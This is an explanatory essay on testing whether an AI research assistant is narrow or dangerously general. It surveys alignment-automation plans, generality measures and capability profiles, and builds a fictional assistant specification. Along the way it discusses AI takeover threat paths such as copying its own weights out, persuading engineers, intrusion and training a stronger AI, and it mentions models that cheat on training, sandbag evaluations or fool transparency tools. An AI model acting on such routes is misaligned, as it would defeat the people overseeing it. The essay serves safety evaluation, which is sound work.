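# Measuring whether an AI research assistant is narrow or dangerously general

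## Why anyone would want a narrow research assistant

An AI research assistant is a system that does some or all of the work of research, such as designing experiments, writing code, proving results or drafting papers. Several plans for making advanced AI safe depend on having one, usually to do AI safety research. Some of these plans also require the assistant to be narrow, meaning capable in a stated set of fields and below stated capability thresholds in others. This requirement is meant to rule out a dangerously general assistant, one with a combination of abilities sufficient for a catastrophic course of action, whatever its makers built it for. Whether a given system is narrow or dangerously general is a factual question that someone has to settle before anyone relies on the answer.

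OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, 2022) claims that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains. It expects these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than humans. The plan gives this point only two sentences, but if it is right, people can get AI help with the hardest safety problems before they have to trust a system that could overpower them. Otherwise, they must solve much of the problem before they can get that help.

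### The work the assistant would do

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems whose work is too difficult for people to check in detail. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular system more aligned, for instance by preparing its training data).

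In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike described two kinds of tasks he wanted to hand over to AI. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second is making decisions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve people's ability to supervise AI on difficult tasks, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the first kind anyway and saw automating the second as his team's job. He wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, because the work left to people limits the pace. If people still do one hundredth of the work, output can grow at most about a hundredfold.

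Chen, Wen and Kirchner give an example of the first bucket in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set teams of five AI agents to reduce one bad behaviour at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small language model. Each agent reads a survey of the literature, proposes a training method, writes it up before there are any results, trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and submits it to a separate evaluator. It repeats this for up to 48 hours. On all ten behaviours, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. On the seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had contributed ideas, it also beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial and the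 agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

Leike had described the strategy in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, calling it a "minimal viable product" for alignment. He argued that people only need to build a system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning the next one, rather than work out by hand how to align a superintelligence. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because a machine can work faster and try many ideas in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it.

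*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets the bar at AI that safely does all the cognitive tasks of alignment research as well as top human experts. It doesn't require the system to be bad at anything. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research at that level. A narrow assistant, by contrast, would have to be able to do the research but unable to do the harm. Carlsmith's expectation allows for such systems but gives no reason to think they exist.

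### Why breadth might add danger

One reason to want a narrow research assistant is that each added ability can give it a new way to cause harm, or supply the missing step in one that was blocked. Leike's list of such abilities for the research assistant included telling coherent lies, breaking through security to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer, and persuading an engineer to copy them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give a longer list for a full AI takeover: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. A system that is very bad at persuasion has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that is good at everything on the list.

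The other reason is that a narrow assistant is less likely to behave in ways nobody foresaw. Developers train and check a model on a sample of situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the rest. The wider the range of tasks a system can take on, the more of its behaviour falls outside that sample. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says an advantage of narrow systems is that they rely less on "potentially shaky or even malign generalization". Leike similarly told Filan that superintelligence would be so general that people would have to align it on everything, not just on the much smaller range of research tasks.

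This second argument is limited, because restricting an assistant to a small range of subjects does not prevent it from cheating. Christiano reports that current training already produces models that cheat to get high scores and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. A narrow assistant could fake its experiments as readily as a broad one, but its narrowness would limit how far the damage can spread.

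Neither argument shows that a *useful* assistant can be narrow. Leike, Schulman and Wu admitted in 2022 that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Filan told Leike that the assistant has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal by non-obvious steps, and be very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, and asked whether that combination is dangerous in itself.

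Leike answered that this was an empirical question, since nobody knows in what order models gain skills as they grow. He added that the assistant would not need long-run goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and combine the results. Filan objected that "look at these results and decide what to do next" only looks like a small task, because a good answer requires keeping the whole research programme in mind. Leike proposed putting the wider goals in the prompt and training the system on whether each step looks good to a human, so that it never learns from how a whole project turned out. He accepted that this would make the system less capable. An in-house assistant does not have to win customers, so its makers can tolerate lower capability.

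It's a reasonable answer to a worry about systems that scheme over months, but a much weaker answer to Filan's original point about how much the assistant would have to know and understand. A system that answers one question at a time can still thoroughly understand security, people and how supervision fails.

### STEM AI, and what it would take to believe in it

Hubinger's overview describes a stricter design called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and keep out anything that would teach it to model humans. They then use transparency tools, methods for reading what a neural network computes from its internal workings, to make sure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". The sandbox is a set of subjects rather than a sealed computer.

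*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the reasons for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI. In its example, people want their AI to design a transit system for a new city, so they first run it on made-up city data and inspect the designs themselves. If the AI has no knowledge of human judgement, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it does model its judges, it may have fitted the design to their approval, and their inspection is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audit. The same would apply to tests of the AI's abilities. They add that a good psychological model of people makes hiding from them, hacking and manipulation easier, and that a system which models humans accurately is only a small design change away from one which manipulates them.

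Human models are hard to avoid. A transit system exists for people to use, so a task involving one includes information about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

Hubinger raises another problem, which is that a model that considers only its permitted subjects might, while solving a problem, build another model that considers more. He therefore wants to require that the network either does no internal search for ways to achieve an objective or searches only myopically, choosing its outputs by a fixed standard and ignoring their later consequences. He also thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with people's, whether or not it models humans. Leaving people out of the training data makes it harder for the system to deceive them, but doesn't make its goals compatible with theirs.

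Narrowness has a serious drawback. Of the eleven proposals, STEM AI is the only one that Hubinger says cannot do alignment work, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. It might cure diseases or develop nanotechnology, but it might also produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. He mentions steering it towards applications that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, but is unsure that this would work.

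So STEM AI and OpenAI's assistant are narrow in different ways, and they conflict over whether the assistant should understand people. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought language models well suited to alignment research because they come "preloaded" with knowledge of human values. Their plan requires the assistant to understand people, while Hubinger's safety argument holds only if it doesn't. An evaluator can't tell from the word "narrow" alone which kind of assistant is meant.

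Both proposals still require measuring the finished model, because choosing narrow training data does not guarantee a narrow model. If Kumar and Garrabrant are right that puzzles leak information about their makers, even a developer who has filtered the data carefully has to check what the model learned. Transparency tools might show this, though Hubinger himself, writing about another of the proposals, doubts that they would work against a model that actively tries to trick them. If they don't work, someone has to test the model on problems from outside its sandbox. Leike proposed a similar test for his assistant, comparing how good it is at lying and at copying itself out of the laboratory with how much it helps with alignment research.

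### Capability, breadth and independence

The two sentences from 2022 combine properties that an evaluator has to distinguish. "Much smarter than humans" describes how capable a system is, while "general-purpose" describes its breadth, the range of fields and kinds of task in which it is capable. A few lines later, Leike, Schulman and Wu add that language models "aren't independent agents" out of the box, which concerns how much a system does without a person directing each step.

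A chess engine is far better than any human at chess and useless at everything else. It has little independence, since it only picks a move and waits. Gemma-2-2B, the small chatbot in which Chen and colleagues tried to reduce deception, has about two billion adjustable numbers, few by present standards. A model of that size, by contrast, can write a paragraph on tax law, poetry or chemistry but is expert in none of them. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is both highly capable and broad. Its independence depends partly on the software around it. Claude Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that Chen and colleagues used for their agents, can answer a single question and stop. Inside their software, with a memory file, a shared leaderboard and permission to train other models, it kept working for up to two days.

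None of the three properties settles the question of danger by itself. A system that knew only how to design pathogens would be extremely narrow and still be dangerous. The small chatbot is broad but not very capable. Leike's scheme of small tasks limits independence but not breadth. So does Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which is meant to explain the world without acting in it. A developer who calls an assistant safe because it is narrow may well be thinking of its limited capability or independence, which require different tests.

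A capability test is a set of tasks that shows what a system can do when given a fair chance, as distinct from what it tends to do. Evaluators provide that chance through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, supporting software or further training to bring out the model's best performance. Carlsmith lists several ways people can fail to get good research out of a model that is capable of it, including too few examples of the desired work, too little effort on the particular task, and a model that deliberately holds back. Such a failure is much worse for an evaluator trying to show that an ability is absent than for a developer who wants the research, because a badly elicited model and an incapable one get the same score.

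The results serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Narrowness would normally support an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried.

### The assistants of 2026

The research assistants that leading laboratories use in 2026 are general-purpose models. Leike's own idea has also moved in this direction. He co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which describes autonomous agents built to work on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to building their successors, and asks whether they can help alignment researchers as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff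 get 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that the agents provide technical help and monitor training runs as well as writing code. It adds that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and the reverse is also true. The claim of narrowness therefore mostly concerns systems that somebody would have to build from restricted data, as Hubinger imagined, or make by removing skills from a general model. The general model probably had those skills at the start, so the developer has to show that they are gone.

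## Definitions of breadth and the scores they give

To show that an assistant lacks wider skills, a developer first needs a way to define how broad its skills are. Several definitions exist, but most were meant for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, or for writing rules about it. They weren't meant for certifying that a system is harmless, which becomes obvious when one applies them to a research assistant.

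Suppose a company has an assistant that does machine-learning research as well as a good professional. It reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and drafts the results, but it is useless at biology, politics and breaking into computers. If any useful assistant is narrow, this one is, so a definition that counts it as general or leaves its status unclear is a poor one for telling narrow assistants from dangerously general ones.

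### Narrow and general as categories

The simplest definitions sort systems into classes. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, separates narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Within each class, Morris and colleagues rank systems by how they compare with skilled adults. They put AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at the top of the narrow class and the ChatGPT of 2023 at the bottom of the general class.

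Two evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the machine-learning assistant is narrow or general, depending on how they read "clearly scoped". Machine-learning research is a single occupation, which suggests that the assistant is narrow. But the work consists of reading, programming, statistics, planning and writing, and researchers constantly have to learn new things. An assistant that can learn this way has some of the metacognitive ability that Morris and colleagues associate with general systems.

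In their 2025 paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use five levels of generality instead of two classes, ranging from systems confined to a single task to fully general ones. They grade autonomy separately. The extra levels make it easier to place the machine-learning assistant, which probably belongs in the lower part of the scale. But a level depends on how many kinds of task a system can do rather than which ones, so an equally versatile assistant for designing toxins would get the same level.

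Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which roughly correspond to independence, breadth and capability. He wants strict liability for developers whose systems are high in all three, and safe harbours for developers of more limited systems. He lists "AI-powered research tools" as an example of tool AI, which can combine narrow AI with general-purpose AI of roughly human level, provided people have guaranteed control over it. A research assistant could therefore count as a tool without being narrow. The same model would fit that category less well as its developers let it work longer without supervision.

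Aguirre also defines narrowness in a way that is more useful to a tester. He writes that a narrow AI is like ordinary software in that people can predict its scope and behaviour, even if they can't predict its results. A top chess program makes moves that nobody foresaw, but it only plays chess. Even the scope of a general-purpose model can surprise people. GPT-4's makers trained it to generate text accurately, and it developed many abilities that they neither predicted nor intended.

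He uses this point against people who call language models narrow because they are trained to predict words. Predicting words well takes many different abilities, so the training task is a poor guide to a system's breadth. Under Aguirre's definition, a single clear success outside the expected scope would count against a developer's claim that an assistant is narrow.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition includes no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rule of thumb that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines also describe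 models that exceed this threshold but are too narrow to count, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or simulate the weather.

The machine-learning assistant doesn't look much like any of these. It generates language and does many distinct tasks within its field, and a model that good would almost certainly have taken more than 10²³ operations to train. So it would most likely count as general-purpose despite its ignorance of biology. That's defensible in a law that uses the definition to decide which companies have to document their models, but it makes the legal label weak evidence of danger. The label's absence is equally weak evidence of safety, since a model that only designs pathogens has a narrow task. The Act's definition also leaves out models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, so an in-house assistant might fall outside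 it however broad it was.

### Averages over many tasks

Other authors use a number instead of a category. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, long-term memory, and processing images and sound. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred.

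The ten separate scores are informative, but they mostly measure abilities that every field uses. The machine-learning assistant might do very well on mathematics and text and badly on sight and hearing. Knowledge of all subjects together is worth only ten points, so teaching the assistant a great deal of biology would add a few points at most, and improving its hearing might add as many.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They define generality as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks:

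E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. The generality score depends heavily on Q. Suppose the machine-learning assistant gets full marks on every task in its field and zero on everything else. If nine tenths of the tasks drawn from Q come from machine learning, as they might if a company based Q on its own daily work, the assistant's generality is 0.9. If only one tenth do, its generality is 0.1.

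Dhar and colleagues point out that two models with the same average score may fail in different places, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. To tell such models apart, they adopt an approach from José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who has long worked on measuring generality.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe generality as the ability to solve all problems up to some level of difficulty. They illustrate this with two calculators. One that can multiply only even numbers is not very general. An ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication, even though it fails on very long numbers. Both fail on infinitely many problems, but the pocket calculator fails only on the hard ones.

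Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues gave the measure its full form in 2021. An evaluator assigns each task a difficulty h and plots the share of tasks that the system solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). The difficulty can come from the task itself, for instance from the size of a maze, or from how often other systems fail at it. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

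If a system solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, the area equals that difficulty. Unlike an average score, the area doesn't depend on how many tasks in the test are far too hard for the system. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) plots the results of a simple learning program with an average score of 0.28 and a capability, measured as this area, of 3.32. Adding more and more tasks that were far too hard for the program would push its average towards zero but leave its capability at 3.32.

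Generality also requires H, the mean difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, with every level of difficulty counting equally:

H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

If a system solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, its successes lie evenly between 0 and Ψ, so H is half of Ψ and 2H − Ψ is zero. Any other curve with the same area must have some of its successes at higher difficulties, which makes 2H − Ψ positive. Multiplying this by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread, in the same units as difficulty:

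S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ))

Generality is 1/S, so it's highest when the cutoff is cleanest.

Three systems can all have a capability of 4 but differ in generality. The first solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above it. Its H is 2, so S = √(4 × (4 − 4)) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 8. Its H is 4, so S = √(4 × (8 − 4)) = 4 and its generality is 0.25. The third solves every task between difficulties 4 and 8 and none that are easier. Its H is 6, so S is about 5.7 and its generality is about 0.18. All three would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty up to 8.

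The measure can identify real specialists. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied it to letter series, puzzles in which one continues a sequence such as a, c, e, g. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 people who took the same test. The programs solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but missed simple ones that didn't. A narrow research assistant would probably have a similar curve.

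The result depends on the measure of difficulty. The same researchers compared 419 programs for telling three species of iris apart. By one measure, the most general program was a kind of decision tree; by another, it was a support vector machine, which works quite differently. For a research assistant, somebody would first have to put chemistry problems and persuasion tasks on a common scale of difficulty.

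Generality scores also depend on the formula, so they are comparable only if they come from the same one. Dhar and colleagues print a different formula for spread, which gives the first of the three systems above a score of about 2.3 instead of 0.

### What the generality formula misses

Suppose that all fields are the same size and that each contains tasks at every difficulty up to 10. A system has mastered a share c of the fields completely and can do nothing in the others. Its success rate is then c at every difficulty, so Ψ = 10c, H = 5 and

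S = √(10c(10 − 10c)) = 10√(c(1 − c))

This expression has the same value for c and 1 − c, so a system that covers 10 percent of fields gets the same generality score as one that covers 90 percent.

| Share of fields covered | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The system that covers one field in a hundred scores as the most general of the four, because spread measures distance from a clean cutoff and a system that can do almost nothing is very close to having one at zero. The 2021 work also has a rescaled version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, but it gives 0 to every flat curve, so all four systems would tie.

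Burden and Hernández-Orallo reply to this kind of objection by saying that one should usually compare the generality of systems with similar capability. The systems in the table have capabilities from 0.1 to 9, so by that standard they shouldn't be compared. When capability is fixed at 4, the generality scores do follow breadth. A system that covers 80 percent of fields up to difficulty 5 scores 0.5, one that covers half of them up to difficulty 8 scores 0.25, and one that covers a tenth up to difficulty 40 scores 0.08.

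The reply also rules out the comparison an assessor is most likely to want. A developer who makes a narrow assistant by removing skills from a general model has to show how the two differ. But removing skills reduces the area under the curve, so the assistant and the original won't have similar capabilities if the developer has removed much. If the original covered 90 percent of fields and the assistant covers 10 percent, both score 0.33. The assessor could compare the assistant with an unrelated system that has a capability of 1, but would then learn only which of those two is more general.

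The other problem is that the formula doesn't depend on which fields a system has mastered. Suppose there are ten fields of equal size. One assistant has mastered number theory, structural engineering and weather forecasting up to difficulty 10. Another has mastered breaking into computers, designing pathogens and persuading people to the same difficulty. For both, c is 0.3, capability is 3, spread is about 4.6 and generality is about 0.22. Comparing systems only at similar capability doesn't help, because the two capabilities are identical. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture whether a system performs tasks in "wildly different areas of problem-space".

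In their paper, they argue that generality both raises and lowers risk. A more general system is riskier because it can do more kinds of task, so guaranteeing its safety takes longer. It is also more predictable, since anyone who knows how hard a task is has a good idea of whether the system will manage it.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo add a third factor, control, meaning how reliably and deliberately a system acts. They illustrate these factors precisely with a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a pit. The difficulty of a grid is the probability that an agent moving at random would fail to reach the goal, and the risk is the probability of falling into the pit. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable, while one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist. They argue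 that more control means less risk in this grid world, because a deliberate agent strays less from the path to the goal.

This position paper leaves the experiments to future work. Its pits also represent accidents. Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that deliberate action offers no such reassurance when a system's goals conflict with people's, which is what worries people who want a narrow assistant.

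If a perfectly general system fails a task, it will also fail every harder one, so testers could use fairly easy tasks to show what it can't do. They can't assume this about a specialist system, which may fail easy tasks and solve hard ones, as the letter-series programs did. The narrower an assistant is, the less testers can infer from its failure on one kind of task about its performance on another, and the more separate tests they need.

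### Profiles over many scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single curve with eighteen scales. Eleven are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and "mind modelling" (working out what others believe, want and feel). Five are for knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A separate measure covers how hard it is to guess the answer.

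Each scale has a written guide to its levels, from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions per level. The language model GPT-4o uses these guides to rate how much of each ability a test question demands. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a common answer. The correlation between the agreed ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (published sets of test questions).

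The researchers then gave these questions to 15 language models. For each ability, they plotted a model's success against the level the questions demand, leaving out questions that demand a higher level of anything else, so that a failure is more likely to be due to the ability in question. A model's ability score is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62 percent of the natural-science knowledge questions right and had an ability score of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues note that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40 without changing the ability score.

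One can compare a profile like this with a task's demands. In their simplified example with four abilities, a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that. A claim of narrowness could take the same form. A developer might state that an assistant reaches level 5 in the formal sciences and stays below level 2 in mind modelling, and a tester could show that the claim is false if the assistant's scores don't match.

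Zhou and colleagues also tested how well these ratings predict success on individual questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor that estimates, from a question's ratings, the probability that the model will answer it correctly. Their main score, the AUROC, is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones, was 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for tasks the predictor had never seen, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks.

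A rival predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar questions but only 0.79 on new tasks. The scales therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks. The loss on new benchmarks was largest, between 0.05 and 0.11, for models trained to reason at length before answering. Most of today's research assistants are built on such models.

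*Nature* published the work in 2026. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88 percent on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 preprint, those two models have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar questions. If the 88 percent comes from those AUROCs, it doesn't mean that 88 percent of the predictions were correct.

An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for choosing a model for a job. It is much less reassuring in an argument that a model lacks an ability, because when a question the model solved is compared with one it failed, the predictor gives the solved question the lower chance of success a quarter of the time. Safety assessors worry about the successes that nobody predicted. A profile can help them decide where to look, but somebody still has to test the assistant in the fields where it is supposed to be incapable.

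The 50 percent threshold is also too high for this purpose. An assistant with an ability of 2 will still solve some tasks at level 3. If it succeeds one time in five and each attempt is independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which may be all an attacker needs. For some excluded skills, a developer would have to set a far lower threshold, which would take many more questions to test.

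The published scales have other gaps. Only about 300 questions measure mind modelling, few tasks require a system to act and adapt as an agent would, and everything is in text. There are also too few very hard questions to find the best models' ceiling, since those models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. The natural science scale combines physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy, so an assistant that knew a lot of astronomy but no virology could get the same score as one with the opposite knowledge. A safety assessor would have to add more scales, which Zhou and colleagues say others can do.

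Two of their findings should still interest anyone who wants to show that a model lacks a skill. The first is that many benchmarks depend on abilities other than the ones they are supposed to measure. A civil service examination in their collection is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also demands considerable competence in several other things, so a model could reason well and still fail. Similarly, a low score on a test of some dangerous skill might come from a weakness in something else, which a user's help or the next version of the model could remove.

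Models trained to reason step by step did better at mind modelling as well as at logic and mathematics, even when the models were fairly small. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 300 questions. But a developer who trains an assistant to reason better may also improve a social skill the assistant is supposed to lack.

A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), uses sixteen of the scales to choose small subsets of questions that stand in for a full benchmark. This is sensible for getting a general picture of a model, but riskier for finding an unexpected skill, because a smaller test has fewer questions that might reveal one.

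### Which definition an assessor should use

A claim that an assistant is narrow is worth testing only if some result could show it to be false. The claim is hard to refute when narrowness is defined by membership of a broad category. If the machine-learning assistant wrote excellent malware, its developer could say that programming was always within its scope. Averages are also a weak test, since a system can gain a dangerous skill while its overall score hardly changes. No value of 1/S can refute the claim, because the system that covers one field in a hundred can score higher than the one that covers ninety.

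Aguirre's definition, in which people can predict a narrow system's scope, works better if the developer writes down the scope before testing. A profile with a threshold for each ability is better still, because one reliable result above a threshold refutes the claim that the system is narrow, even if the system is weak elsewhere.

Of these definitions, a profile of this kind is also the most closely connected to danger, as long as its scales measure abilities that could do harm. Breadth is only indirect evidence of danger, because a narrow assistant can be dangerous too. Measures of breadth are more useful for deciding how widely to search for harmful abilities than whether an assistant is safe.

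Even a good profile describes only what an assistant can do when it is tested. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and an assistant that learns quickly might soon exceed its thresholds. A more immediate problem is that none of Zhou and colleagues' eighteen scales covers breaking into computers or designing pathogens. Somebody has to decide which skills belong in the profile and what level of each is too high.

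## Listing the skills the assistant needs and the skills it must lack

A developer can make "narrow" testable by writing a specification that lists the skills the assistant must have and the skills it must lack. Mateusz proposed something similar in *Bounded AI might be viable*, written in early 2025 for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies risks from AI. He describes a space with one dimension for every AI capability. The "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" is his name for the region of that space where a system could deliver much of the benefit that people expect from superintelligence but could not cause a catastrophe.

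Mateusz conjectures that this zone exists. As evidence, he cites AlphaFold, which helps biologists and can't cause an existential catastrophe on its own, and the uneven skills of the language models of the time. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. He says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last. Nobody designed them, so a developer can't count on finding them in the next model. If people are unsure whether a system is in the zone, he wants them to be able to interrupt it before it does serious damage.

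One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small pieces of tissue that imitate organs. It has to understand the scientific literature, use search tools well, turn what it reads into a chemical search, design experiments and fix problems while the experiments run. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, because that would help it persuade people. It also must not know enough computer engineering to copy itself or escape. A trustworthy person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it runs, and promising drugs go through full animal and human trials.

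Mateusz mentions two accidents, a reaction that damages equipment and a drug with disastrous effects. The assistant could cause either with the chemistry it needs for its job, so only the checks and trials protect against them. The forbidden skills matter for a different danger, that the assistant escapes people's control.

The two lists are hard to separate in another of his examples, a software-engineering agent. The agent has to write and test software but must be unable to deliberately introduce backdoors (hidden ways into a program) or other vulnerabilities. Yet a programmer who can find and fix a security hole usually knows how to leave one in. The lists also include no numbers, so two testers could disagree about whether an assistant meets the specification.

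Mateusz rules out this approach for alignment research as a whole. To keep a system's effects within bounds, people have to understand the field it works in, and he thinks they understand alignment too poorly for that, given how much could go wrong. He allows only subtasks that people can reliably oversee or verify. Leike wanted much more when he spoke of automating at least 99 percent of the tasks.

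### A specification for an invented assistant

Some experiments on small language models probably meet Mateusz's condition, because people can read the code and rerun the experiment. Suppose a company proposes an assistant called Alder for this work. Alder and all the numbers in its specification are fictional. It designs, runs and writes up interpretability experiments, which investigate what a network computes internally, and evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. It works only on models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and uses one server with eight H100 chips, a type AI companies use for training.

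| Required skill | Invented minimum |
|---|---|
| Reading the literature | Finds nine of the ten papers that experts consider most relevant to a question |
| Designing experiments | Specialists judge half of its designs worth running |
| Machine-learning engineering | Completes 80% of coding tasks that take a skilled engineer eight hours |
| Planning and finishing a project | Finishes half of the projects that take a skilled researcher 16 hours |
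| Writing up results | Other researchers can reproduce 95% of its results from its reports |

The minimums prevent the company from passing the safety tests with a useless assistant. An evaluator should also test the required and excluded skills on the same version of Alder, with the same tools. Otherwise, the company could show that a weakened version is harmless and the full version is useful without showing that any single version is both.

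### Threat paths and the skills that block them

The company could borrow a published list of skills to exclude. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI agents, cites a list of five: agency, deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its present circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge), autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research and development. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several published threat models, including one by Bengio and colleagues that highlights deception, programming and long-term planning.

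These lists only partly agree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no consensus even on what each capability includes, and says the science is too immature to determine at what level a capability becomes dangerous. It adds that separate thresholds usually ignore what happens when capabilities combine.

A threat path makes the combinations explicit. It is a course of events leading to catastrophe, described by the abilities it needs. Alder's specification has three, in deliberately abstract form:

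- Path 1: the assistant plans far ahead, breaks into computers and copies itself to machines outside its developer's control.
- Path 2: the assistant plans far ahead and persuades people to give it money, access or authority.
- Path 3: the assistant plans far ahead and trains a more capable AI, which can do the harm that the assistant can't.

Let P stand for long-range planning, I for intrusion, C for self-copying, S for persuasion and T for training better AI. An assistant can follow at least one of the paths if it has

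P and ((I and C) or S or T)

All three paths need planning, so an assistant that can't plan far ahead can't follow any of them. An assistant that can plan must lack three other skills for every path to be blocked: persuasion, which path 2 needs; the ability to train better AI, which path 3 needs; and either intrusion or self-copying, since path 1 needs both.

Five skills can be present or absent in 32 combinations, 19 of which block all three listed paths. Those 19 include all 16 combinations without planning, but only three of the 16 with it.

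Relying on just three missing skills also leaves more room for error. Suppose the company is 95 percent confident that Alder lacks each skill, and that errors are independent. It can then be only about 86 percent confident that Alder lacks all three of intrusion, persuasion and the ability to train better AI. If it also tests self-copying, path 1 stays open only if both the intrusion and self-copying results are wrong, which raises overall confidence that every path is closed to about 90 percent. The gain is smaller if a single flaw in the tests could hide both skills.

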